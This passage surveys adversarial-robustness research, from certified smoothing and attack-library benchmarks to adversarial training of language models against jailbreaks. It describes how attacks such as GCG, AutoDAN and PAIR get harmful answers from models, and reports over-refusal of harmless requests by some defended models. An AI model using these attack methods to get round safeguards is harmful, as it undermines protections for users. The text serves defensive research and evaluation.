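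*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reintroduced the attack. It uses a PGD-like step to find noise that causes the denoiser to make a damaging mistake, then fine-tunes the classifier on the resulting image. One step was enough on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses no attack and sets σ for each image with a second smoothed network. The certified radius is the smaller of the radius for the choice of σ and the radius for the class.

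The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, again with the best noise level for each radius where a method has several.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, 2019 | 55.5% | 43.3% | 36.8% | 26.9% |
| Diffusion denoiser, no fine-tuning | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 24.0% |
| *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, fine-tuned | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
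| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

The large apparent gain in the last row comes from only 100 test images, so each figure has a standard error of four to five points. On the same test, fine-tuning on random noise instead of attacked noise gave 68%, 59%, 49% and 39%. The attack therefore seems to add something, but much less than the full gap to SmoothAdv. The diffusion systems also use far larger networks than SmoothAdv's ResNet-50, with 552 million weights in the denoiser alone.

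SmoothAdv compares better with later methods on CIFAR-10. Hedayatnia and colleagues reported certified accuracy of 62.8% at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0, while the SmoothAdv results they cite are 63.4% and 39.6%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reached 45.27% at 0.5 and 17.84% at 1.25, below the 49.9% and 26.0% of a single SmoothAdv network with σ = 0.5 in the earlier comparison by Sun and colleagues. Choosing σ per image does help at radius zero and at large radii, with 70.53% accuracy on unaltered images and some certified accuracy beyond radius 2, where that SmoothAdv network has none.

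In 2026, several papers tried to reduce the computation needed for certification rather than improve the training attack. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* reports that only diffusion-based methods outperform its method on ImageNet, and that they take 9 to 12 times as long.

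Some users still avoid SmoothAdv because of the extra compute it needs for training. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) chose MACER because the inner PGD attack "roughly doubles the training cost", which matches the count above for a single step. Plain noise training is also still used. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) trains its smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 and no attack, and certifies it with the 2019 procedure, using 10,000 samples instead of 100,000.

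## How are attack toolkits compared?

Most researchers run PGD, DDN or Auto-PGD from a software library, so a robustness score depends on the library as well as on the attack. Attacks with the same name often have different losses, step sizes or numbers of restarts in different libraries, and some implementations contain mistakes.

### Six libraries

The CleverHans library, which first appeared in 2016, was an attempt to make robustness scores comparable. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, argued that high accuracy under attack can mean either that the network is robust or that the researcher's implementation of the attack is weak. They provided reference implementations for everyone to use in both testing and adversarial training, and asked researchers to report the library's version number, the attacks and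 all the settings. When the developers fix a bug that changes benchmark scores, they raise the first part of the version number to warn users not to compare new results with old ones.

The argument is sound for comparing networks, but Papernot and colleagues also wrote that high accuracy on a CleverHans benchmark assures researchers that a network is robust. High accuracy doesn't show this if the shared attack is weak. Their example of a well-reported result is 97.9% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3, but a network trained with FGSM can do about as well and still have no robustness to PGD.

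Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, preferred to measure robustness by the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network. No practical attack is certain to find the smallest one, so they recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each image. Even their version of FGSM searched for the smallest step that causes an error. They also noted that versions of the same attack often differed in many details, and that much of the available code worked with only one deep-learning framework. Foolbox now works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX.

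The other four libraries have different purposes:

- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, which came from IBM, is the broadest. Besides evasion attacks, it covers tampering with training data, copying a model, and extracting private information from one. It handles tables, audio and video as well as images.
- Torchattacks, which its project page calls *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch*, offers attacks through an interface that resembles PyTorch's own.
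- AdvLib, short for *Adversarial Library*, provides attacks as plain PyTorch functions. Its developers aim to keep it working with new versions of PyTorch.
- DSE-MSU's *DeepRobust* covers attacks and defences for images and for graphs, which are networks of linked items.

The table gives the latest releases listed on package trackers' pages, including Snyk's for *cleverhans*, pepy.tech's for *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, Ecosyste.ms' for *torchattacks* and depscope's for *deeprobust*.

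| Library | Latest release | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 4.0.0 | July 2021 |
| Torchattacks | 3.5.1 | around October 2023 |
| Foolbox | 3.3.4 | March 2024 |
| DeepRobust | 0.2.11 | July 2024 |
| ART | 1.20.1 | July 2025 |
| AdvLib | 0.2.7 | May 2026 |

AdvLib is the only one of the six with a known 2026 release, *Adversarial Library* (2026), published on 30 May. ART comes next, and its documentation describes development as continuous. The others look dormant or nearly so. depscope's *torchattacks* page scores the library 0 out of 25 for maintenance. CleverHans's code did not change between April 2024 and September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The same catalogue shows that DeepRobust's code changed in June 2025, though no new release had followed by that autumn.

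An old release can still be good because the mathematics of PGD has not changed, but its code may stop working with current frameworks, and users may find errors that nobody fixes. People still use old libraries. Ecosyste.ms counted nearly 14,000 downloads of Foolbox in one month of 2026, and SecML-Torch, another toolkit, can run attacks from Foolbox and AdvLib as plugins.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

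*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why published comparisons of attacks are unreliable. Researchers test on different networks with different measures, use reimplementations that nobody has checked against the original code, and allow some attacks far more computation than others.

AttackBench, which the same group introduced in 2024, holds these things fixed. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks from the six libraries and the attacks' original code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, including undefended classifiers, adversarially trained ones, one network from certified training, and one whose defence works by obscuring its gradients. On ImageNet, the researchers dropped the implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10.

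AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 steps of PGD. It counts forward and backward passes with a wrapper around the network. Once an attack reaches the cap, the wrapper returns a correct classification and a zero gradient for every input, so the attack's code can finish without crashing but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation the attack tried, because some implementations return the last perturbation even when an earlier one was better.

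Because fixed-budget attacks are not designed to find small perturbations, AttackBench runs them ten times per image at different values of ε, with about 200 queries per run. In l-infinity, the search starts at 1/255. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that fails and one that succeeds, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. For example, an attack that succeeds only at 5/255 or more would fail at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeed at 8/255. The remaining six runs would narrow the interval to a width of one sixteenth of 1/255.

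The results give a curve of robust accuracy against ε for each attack on each network. AttackBench also draws a curve for an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. If A is the network's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero, an attack's optimality score is

(A·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A·ε₀ − area under the best curve).

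The product A·ε₀ is the area of a box that contains both curves. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ leaves accuracy at A throughout, so its curve fills the box and it scores 0. An attack that matches the best one on every image scores 1. Suppose A is 0.9 and ε₀ is 1, so the box has an area of 0.9. If the area is 0.30 under the best curve and 0.36 under the tested attack's, the score is

(0.9 − 0.36) / (0.9 − 0.30) = 0.54/0.60 = 0.9.

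The area under a curve equals the average size of the perturbations the attack needed, counting images the network already gets wrong as zero and capping the rest at ε₀. So in the example, the tested attack scored 0.9 even though it needed perturbations 20% larger on average than the best ones.

The score also depends on the single hardest image, because that image determines ε₀. If one image out of 10,000 needed a perturbation of 2 instead of 1, both areas would barely change, but the box would double to 1.8. The same attack would then score 1.44/1.50 = 0.96. Small differences between high scores can therefore correspond to larger differences in perturbation size. Scores on different networks are also not strictly comparable, although AttackBench averages them to produce its ranking.

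### Which attacks lead

The table shows the three highest-scoring attacks in each norm on CIFAR-10. The basic iterative method is PGD without a random start.

| Norm | Attack | Score | Run time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | DDN | 92.9% | 278 |
| l2 | Auto-PGD | 92.9% | 709 |
| l2 | Auto-PGD, targeted | 92.2% | 642 |
| l-infinity | Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6% | 626 |
| l-infinity | Auto-PGD | 97.5% | 712 |
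| l-infinity | Basic iterative method | 94.6% | 692 |

The leads are small. In l2, FMN came fifth with 90.8%, about two points behind DDN. When Cinà and colleagues repeated the l-infinity test with one image at a time, ordinary Auto-PGD scored 98.5% and the targeted version 97.7%, so their order means little. On ImageNet, DDN again led in l2 and targeted Auto-PGD led in l-infinity. Auto-PGD is surprisingly good at finding small perturbations, given that Croce and Hein designed it for a fixed perturbation budget.

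The run times depend more on the software than on the attacks. In l-infinity, AdvLib's PGD took 282 seconds and Foolbox's basic iterative method took 692, though both used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes per image. When run on one image at a time, they took almost the same time. The gap in batched runs is probably because the search for ε needs a different budget for each image, and among these libraries only AdvLib's fixed-budget attacks accept per-image budgets.

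Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, as PGD does. None of the top-ranked attacks keeps its step size fixed during a run, and most of the others near the top also shrink their steps. Momentum and the Adam optimiser appear only occasionally. AttackBench compared complete attacks and did not test these features one by one. Ordinary PGD, which uses a fixed step size, came fourth in l-infinity on CIFAR-10, so an adaptive step size is not essential for a good score. It may matter less here because PGD restarts at each new budget in the search.

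### One attack, several versions

Switching libraries sometimes changed the score more than switching attacks. The original code for Auto-PGD in l1 scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, and ART's version scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to a default setting, since ART restarts the attack five times while the original runs it once. At roughly 200 queries per run, a failed attack with five restarts could use 1,000 queries at a single budget. Two such failures would use up the query cap before the search had tried the other budgets.

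If that explanation is right, the low score is partly due to the test setup. Someone who runs ART's Auto-PGD at one fixed ε, with no cap on queries, would benefit from the extra restarts. The restarts may not explain the whole gap, though. AttackBench lists the 90.9% under a version of Auto-PGD designed for l1 and the lower score under plain Auto-PGD, so the two programs may differ in more than their defaults. The gap is much smaller in l-infinity, where no special version exists, with ART scoring 77.5% and the original 97.5%.

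On ImageNet, AdvLib's Auto-PGD scored 95.9% in l2 and 97.0% in l-infinity, while the original code scored only 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy by default and AdvLib used the DLR loss. They did not test whether this caused the gap, and it seems an incomplete explanation, because the two versions scored similarly on CIFAR-10 despite the same difference in losses.

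Some implementations of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack use two backward passes to compute the gradients of two logits separately, then subtract them. Subtracting the logits first gives the same gradient with one backward pass. When the total number of passes is capped, the two-pass implementations complete fewer steps.

Cinà and colleagues also found outright coding errors:

- The original code for the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, crashes if it cannot find such a starting point for every image in a batch.
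- Torchattacks' version of DeepFool, an older minimum-norm attack, can crash by looking up a class number that does not exist.
- Foolbox's FMN can crash during projection when it tries to change as few pixels as possible.

Errors that leave the program running are more dangerous than crashes, because the user may not notice them and a broken attack makes the network look robust. For example, Foolbox version 3.3.3 fixed an attack called AdamPGD that had not been using Adam, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*.

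AttackBench includes a check for silent failures. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack can replace the entire image, so it should succeed on every image. Foolbox's Brendel and Bethge attack succeeded on only about 43% of CIFAR-10 images in l-infinity, which suggests a fault in the code or its settings. On the AttackBench website, the developers warn that incorrect evaluations "might have impacted and inflated results in published work". They do not identify any such results, so the scale of the problem is unknown. In the 2025 follow-up, Cinà and colleagues advise users to check a library's attacks before relying on them, especially when safety or regulation depends on the result.

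### What the ranking leaves open

An attack's score depends on which other attacks were used to build the best curve. If a new attack reduced the best area in the worked example from 0.30 to 0.20, the tested attack's score would fall from 0.9 to 0.54/0.70, or about 0.77, although its own results had not changed. A score near 100% therefore means only that an attack nearly matches the best results among the attacks compared, which may not be the true smallest perturbations. All the competing attacks use gradients, so on a network with masked gradients they could all miss the same adversarial examples.

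AttackBench mostly evaluates attacks with their libraries' default settings. This is useful to someone who will run the code unchanged, but the underlying algorithms might rank differently after tuning. Some scores also differ from what the unchanged code would achieve. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses 10,000 steps by default in most libraries, but the researchers shortened it to fit the benchmark's cap, so its low scores reflect a short run. AttackBench also saves the best perturbation itself, so implementations that return the last one score better than they would for their users.

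The evaluators also have a stake in the outcome, because members of their group developed DDN, FMN and AdvLib, all of which did well. Simple favouritism seems unlikely, since their code is public and Auto-PGD, which other researchers developed, leads in l-infinity. But the score rewards small perturbations, which DDN and FMN search for directly.

The AttackBench ranking is at best a rough guide to choosing an attack for training. Adversarial training needs a high loss at a fixed ε after a few steps, whereas AttackBench measures the smallest perturbation found in up to 1,000 steps. Cinà and colleagues did not train any networks. DDN leads AttackBench in l2 on both datasets, but PGD was the better training attack on ImageNet in the SmoothAdv experiments described earlier.

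### Choosing a set of attacks for a budget

No attack in AttackBench scored 100% on average, which suggests that a combination would do better than any single attack. AutoAttack combines four attacks, but the attacks and their settings are fixed. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a method for choosing the combination according to how many queries the user can make.

The researchers began with a pool of minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN and their own minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. They could also target each attack at up to nine wrong classes and restart most of them, though not DDN, from up to five random points. They ran the attacks on 17 robust networks, using 1,000 images for each, and recorded the smallest perturbation after every ten queries. These records let them calculate the score of any combination without running it again.

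The selection starts with an empty set. Each step adds queries to one run, in multiples of 100 and up to 1,000 per run, using whichever change most raises the average optimality score per additional query. Suppose the current score is 0.90, and 200 more queries for one attack would raise it to 0.92, while 500 more for another would raise it to 0.93. The method picks the first, because it gains 0.01 per 100 queries and the second gains only 0.006. This greedy procedure may miss the best set, but testing every combination would take far too long.

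The researchers saved the sets at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger set extends the smaller one, so a user can start with the smallest and continue later. The table shows how the queries are divided, including those used for restarts and targeted runs. ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD are minimum-norm attacks that adjust the weight on misclassification as they run.

| Attack | l2, 4,000 | l2, 12,000 | l-infinity, 4,000 | l-infinity, 12,000 |
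|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 1,000 | 3,000 | not available | not available |
| PDGD | 1,400 | 6,100 | not available | not available |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |
| FMN | 0 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 500 | 1,100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 1,100 | 1,800 | 2,400 | 4,300 |
| DDN | 0 | 0 | not available | not available |

DDN ranks first among l2 attacks in AttackBench but receives no queries. An attack is worth adding to a set only if it finds smaller perturbations than the rest of the set on some images, and DDN presumably does so too rarely to justify the queries it would use. Ranking attacks individually is therefore a poor way to choose which ones to combine.

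### Comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested the sets on 13 networks not used to select them, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Average optimality was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the original 17 networks, so the sets had not become too specialised. The table compares the 12,000-query sets with AutoAttack. The standard budgets are the usual ones for CIFAR-10, and 3.0 in l2 and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet.

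| | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Average optimality, AutoAttack | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Average optimality, chosen set | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Networks where the set's optimality is at least as high | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Networks where the set is at least as strong at the standard ε | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Mean robust accuracy under the set, relative to AutoAttack | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

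In l-infinity, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger than the chosen set of attacks at the budget where people normally use it, by about two images in a thousand. It also takes fewer queries, even on the most robust networks. But the chosen set gives the whole curve over ε, while AutoAttack needs a separate run for each point.

The advantage over whole curves is probably a little smaller than it looks. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines to get a curve. Wherever the true curve bends upwards, as it usually does towards the end, a straight line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. This could matter in l-infinity, where the averages differ by less than half a point.

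The l2 result is stronger, but it comes from 13 networks that were not trained specifically against l2 attacks. The largest gains were on ImageNet networks trained against l-infinity, where robust accuracy was up to 4.8 points lower under the set than under AutoAttack. The original 17 networks also included four CIFAR-10 networks trained against l2, and for these the two results were within 0.1 points of each other at the standard budget. AutoAttack therefore seems to be weak in l2 mainly when it is used to measure how well robustness transfers from another norm.

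More queries bring quickly diminishing returns in l-infinity. Increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised average optimality on the 13 networks from 99.29% to 99.57% in l-infinity and from 98.83% to 99.56% in l2.

All the attacks in the pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients, to test such defences. Until the pool includes a gradient-free attack, replacing AutoAttack with one of the chosen sets removes a safeguard that exposed several false claims of robustness in 2020.

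### Rankings that change with ε

Leaderboards such as RobustBench rank defences at a single perturbation budget ε in each norm. If two networks' accuracy curves cross, their order depends on whether ε is above or below the crossing. Scionis and colleagues ranked their networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Across those budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in l2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two in l-infinity.

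Some of this reordering reflects small differences in accuracy. At the standard l2 budget, eight of the CIFAR-10 networks have robust accuracies within six points of each other, so a modest change in the curves can reorder them all. But large gaps can reverse too. Under AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 0.5, a network by Wang and colleagues trained only against l-infinity kept 71.1% accuracy, while a network trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity together kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second network overtakes the first.

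Scionis and colleagues also use areas to rank defences without choosing an ε. For each image, they find the network in their collection that takes the largest perturbation to fool. They then draw the curve of an imaginary defence that is as robust on each image as the best network for that image. A real network's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its curve divided by the area under this ideal curve. With areas of 0.30 and 0.40, for instance, the index would be 0.75.

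The index can change which network comes first. In l-infinity on CIFAR-10, a network by Gowal and colleagues had 66.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, third in the collection and 1.2 points behind the leader. On the index it came first with 87.7%, almost four points ahead of the next network. In l2, a network trained against three norms scored 60.4% on the index and the one by Wang and colleagues scored 59.5%, although the network by Wang and colleagues was ahead at 0.5. The ranking hardly changed when the attack set grew from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, so the smallest set is enough to rank networks.

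The index does not require a particular ε, but it gives equal weight to every budget up to the largest perturbation that any image in the collection withstood. Some of those budgets are large enough to change what a person sees, and robustness to them may be worthless or even undesirable. A network can also have a high index because it does well at large budgets, even if it does poorly at the small ones a user cares about. Scionis and colleagues recommend also looking at the curves, which are more useful than the index for choosing a network.

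They also suggest using curves to save computation when comparing a new defence with an established one. More queries can only lower a network's measured robustness. In their example, the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established defence's curve after 12,000, so the new defence can be rejected with a third of the queries. This assumes that the established defence's curve is close to its true robustness, since a better attack might lower that curve too.

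## Can the same attacks train language models?

PGD works on images because small changes to the pixels still produce a valid image. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and there are no valid tokens in between for small changes to produce. The attacker's aim is usually different too. In most of this research, the attacker looks for a jailbreak, which is a version of a harmful request that gets a harmful answer when the model should refuse.

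A language model's first layer turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and everything after that is continuous. An attacker can therefore compute a gradient for the embeddings, but a step along it almost always ends at a vector that belongs to no token. The greedy coordinate gradient attack (GCG) instead uses the gradient only to choose candidate token swaps, then runs the model on hundreds of candidates and keeps the best one. R2D2, by Mazeika and colleagues, runs GCG during training. Even with the attack cut to five steps per update, each adversarial prompt takes about 2,570 forward and backward passes.

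Two cheaper methods give up on real text during training. One perturbs the embeddings and the other perturbs activations deeper in the network.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT). Let E(x) be the embeddings of a harmful request x, ŷ a harmful answer and y a refusal. The attack solves

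max over δ of log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i,

where p is the probability the model gives to an answer. The projection treats each token's perturbation separately, in its own l2 ball. The attack takes ten steps, or 20 passes. The published update uses the l-infinity sign step, so the attack may be weaker than a true l2 attack of the same length.

With the perturbation fixed, training minimises

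−0.5 log p(y | E(x) + δ) + 0.5 log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u).

The first term teaches the model to refuse under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third preserves helpfulness by training on ordinary conversations (x_u, y_u) without an attack. Without this third term, the model could do well on the first two by refusing everything. The second term has no lower limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues nearly switch it off once it falls below a cutoff.

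A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations, because it ties the new model to the original one, p₀. It computes

h = log[p(y | E(x) + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log[p(ŷ | E(x) + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's should then be e², or about 7.4, times as high under attack as it was in the original model without one.

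The table shows how often three attacks on real text succeeded. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has a second language model reword the request repeatedly. Each test used 40 harmful requests, and the last column covers 40 harmless ones.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
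| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60.0% | 42.5% |

CAT helped a great deal against GCG and AutoDAN but little or not at all against PAIR on these two models. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the CAPO result as 100% robustness, but a fourth attack, which fills the prompt with examples, succeeded on 17.5% of requests. Even when an attack fails on all 40 requests, its true success rate could still be about 7%. The R2D2 model refused most of the harmless requests, apparently because they were phrased as commands, like the harmful ones in its training data.

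The attack does seem to be necessary. On Gemma-2B, CAPO training without perturbations lowered GCG's success rate only from 70% to 67.5%. Training with a single attack step lowered it to 7.5%, and training with ten steps lowered it to 17.5%. The single-step model was tested only against GCG, so this doesn't rule out catastrophic overfitting.

### Perturbing the hidden activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the perturbation to a hidden layer. If f computes that layer's activations and g turns them into an output, the attack solves

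max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with the norm of δ at most ε.

The attack searches with PGD and clips the activations to the range seen in the current batch, much as an image attack clips pixels. Casper and colleagues hope that deeper layers represent concepts more abstractly, so that a small change there can trigger failures that are hard to find from the input. They do not expect a real attacker to edit activations. With Llama-2-7B, latent training removed backdoors better than embedding training on one dataset and worse on another. They did not test jailbreaks.

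Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did, using a targeted attack. It minimises

−log p(ŷ) − log(1 − p(y)),

where both probabilities are those under the perturbation. Training minimises the same expression with y and ŷ swapped. The attack perturbs four layers at once, each with its own l2 budget, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. To preserve helpfulness, Sheshadri and colleagues either train on ordinary conversations or penalise the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on them. The KL penalty generally worked better.

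On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 19.7% of the time before training, 3.9% after refusal training alone, and 0.9% after refusal training with embedding and latent attacks. Refusal training alone therefore gave most of the gain against GCG. Training with the embedding and latent attacks mattered more against PAIR, whose success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% after refusal training alone but fell to 3.3% with those attacks included. The final model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

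These rates depend heavily on the program that judges whether an answer is harmful. Using a different judge raised GCG's success rate against the original model from 19.7% to 59.6%, and PAIR's from 8.9% to 54.0%. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### What ε means when there is no text in the ball

In an embedding attack, usually only the centre of the ε-ball is text, whereas in an image attack every point in the ball that respects the pixel limits is an image, at least before rounding. For Mistral-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to 0.05 times the average length of the model's embeddings. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart. A jailbreak typically adds or replaces many tokens, which puts it well outside the ball.

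The training perturbations and the real attacks therefore have almost nothing in common except the unaltered prompt. Even a proof of robustness throughout the embedding ball would guarantee nothing about jailbreaks, whereas for images, robustness in one norm guarantees at least some robustness in another.

A given ε also has no fixed meaning. Suppose we multiply every embedding by 10 and make the next layer divide by 10. The model answers every prompt as before, but a perturbation of the same length has a tenth of the effect. Pixels don't have this problem, because their scale is fixed.

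Perturbations to activations are harder still to interpret. Casper and colleagues note that no real input can produce some of the perturbed states, and that they have no principled way to choose the perturbation size. Activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, so an l2 ball treats very different changes as equal. When Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the directions in an experiment on removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books, the model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. Researchers tune ε in these methods by trial and error, as a training setting, and it doesn't describe what an attacker can do.

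### Does this robustness carry over to real prompts?

Geometry offers no guarantee, so the case for these methods depends on measurements. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the reported p-value, 0.0075, is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma.

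In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper bound on its error when an attacker alters those examples, and this bound falls as the ε used on the embeddings in training increases. But their formula for the trained model also shows that, if the embedding matrix stays fixed, a very large ε pushes every prediction towards zero, so the model is stable because it ignores its input, like a chatbot that refuses every request.

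Their experiments on real models show a similar tradeoff. On Mistral-7B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 74.6% to 7.4% and PAIR's from 56.0% to 12.2%, but the share of the model's ordinary answers that a judge preferred to those of an older reference model fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. Fu and Wang added a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix, which raised this share to 29.1%. The penalty raised the share more on Vicuna-7B, from 36.7% to 65.1%, but lowered it on Llama-3.1-8B, from 45.7% to 29.7%.

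*MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) provides the strongest evidence against easy transfer. It tested models with seven kinds of attack, including the plain request, and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded, as AutoAttack does for images. Under this stricter test, at least one attack succeeded for most requests against models trained with CAT.

Their own method, MixAT, first rewords the harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording. Its allowed set is

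{E(x′) + δ : x′ is a rewording of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}.

On average, half of the training batches start from rewordings and half from the original requests. The loss has the same three parts as CAT's. The table compares the methods. Its last column shows the share of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, that each model answered.

| Model and training | Broken by at least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
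|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, rewordings only | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent training | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 100% | 98.8% |
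| Qwen2.5-32B, CAT | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT | 7.5% | 47.2% |

Combining rewordings with perturbations worked much better than using either alone. Updating the attacks as the model trained also mattered. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the adversarial examples in advance, using the original model, the share of broken requests on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%. The latent-training result in the table comes from a released model, and their own attempt to reproduce it gave 67.5%.

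MixAT's main drawback is that models trained with it refuse too many harmless requests. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. The problem is much less visible on an easier set of 40 harmless questions, where the same model answered 90%.

### What it costs

R2D2 takes about 708 times as many passes as CAT and 300 times as many as CAPO. The difference in money and GPU time is smaller, probably because GPUs can evaluate many of GCG's candidates in parallel. Dékány and colleagues estimate that training Zephyr-7B costs $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT, $11 with MixAT and $8 with latent training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes as their method but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours.

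MixAT costs less than CAT only because it makes 300 updates instead of 760. Each MixAT update takes about 50% longer. Using GCG for a tenth of the training examples reduced the share of requests for which an attack succeeded on Zephyr-7B from 15% to 7.5%, but raised the cost to about $80.

### Reweighting the hardest prompts

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attacks of CAT, CAPO and MixAT but changes how training combines the losses. Its method, WARDEN, gives each harmful prompt a weight proportional to exp(L/T), where L is the prompt's loss under attack and T changes during training. If T = 1 and two prompts have losses of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the weight.

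On Mistral-7B, this lowered the average attack success rate after CAPO training from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version lowered CAT's average from 6.25% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless questions. Another version lowered it to 4.5% with little loss of usefulness. Adding WARDEN to MixAT lowered MixAT's average from 3.1% to 1.25%.

These low averages partly reflect the choice of attacks. Zhang and colleagues used plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. In the *MixAT* tests, those four attacks succeeded against CAT-trained Llama-3-8B only 3.1% of the time on average, while the three attacks that automatically reword the request succeeded 49% of the time. WARDEN may also help against rewording, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it against any of those three attacks.

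*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adversarial training as effective against the types of attack used in training. The results for language models support a slightly broader claim, since training on embedding perturbations often also protects against GCG, though much less reliably against rewording. These studies trained only open models with at most 32 billion weights, most of them released in 2023 or 2024, and no 2026 frontier models.
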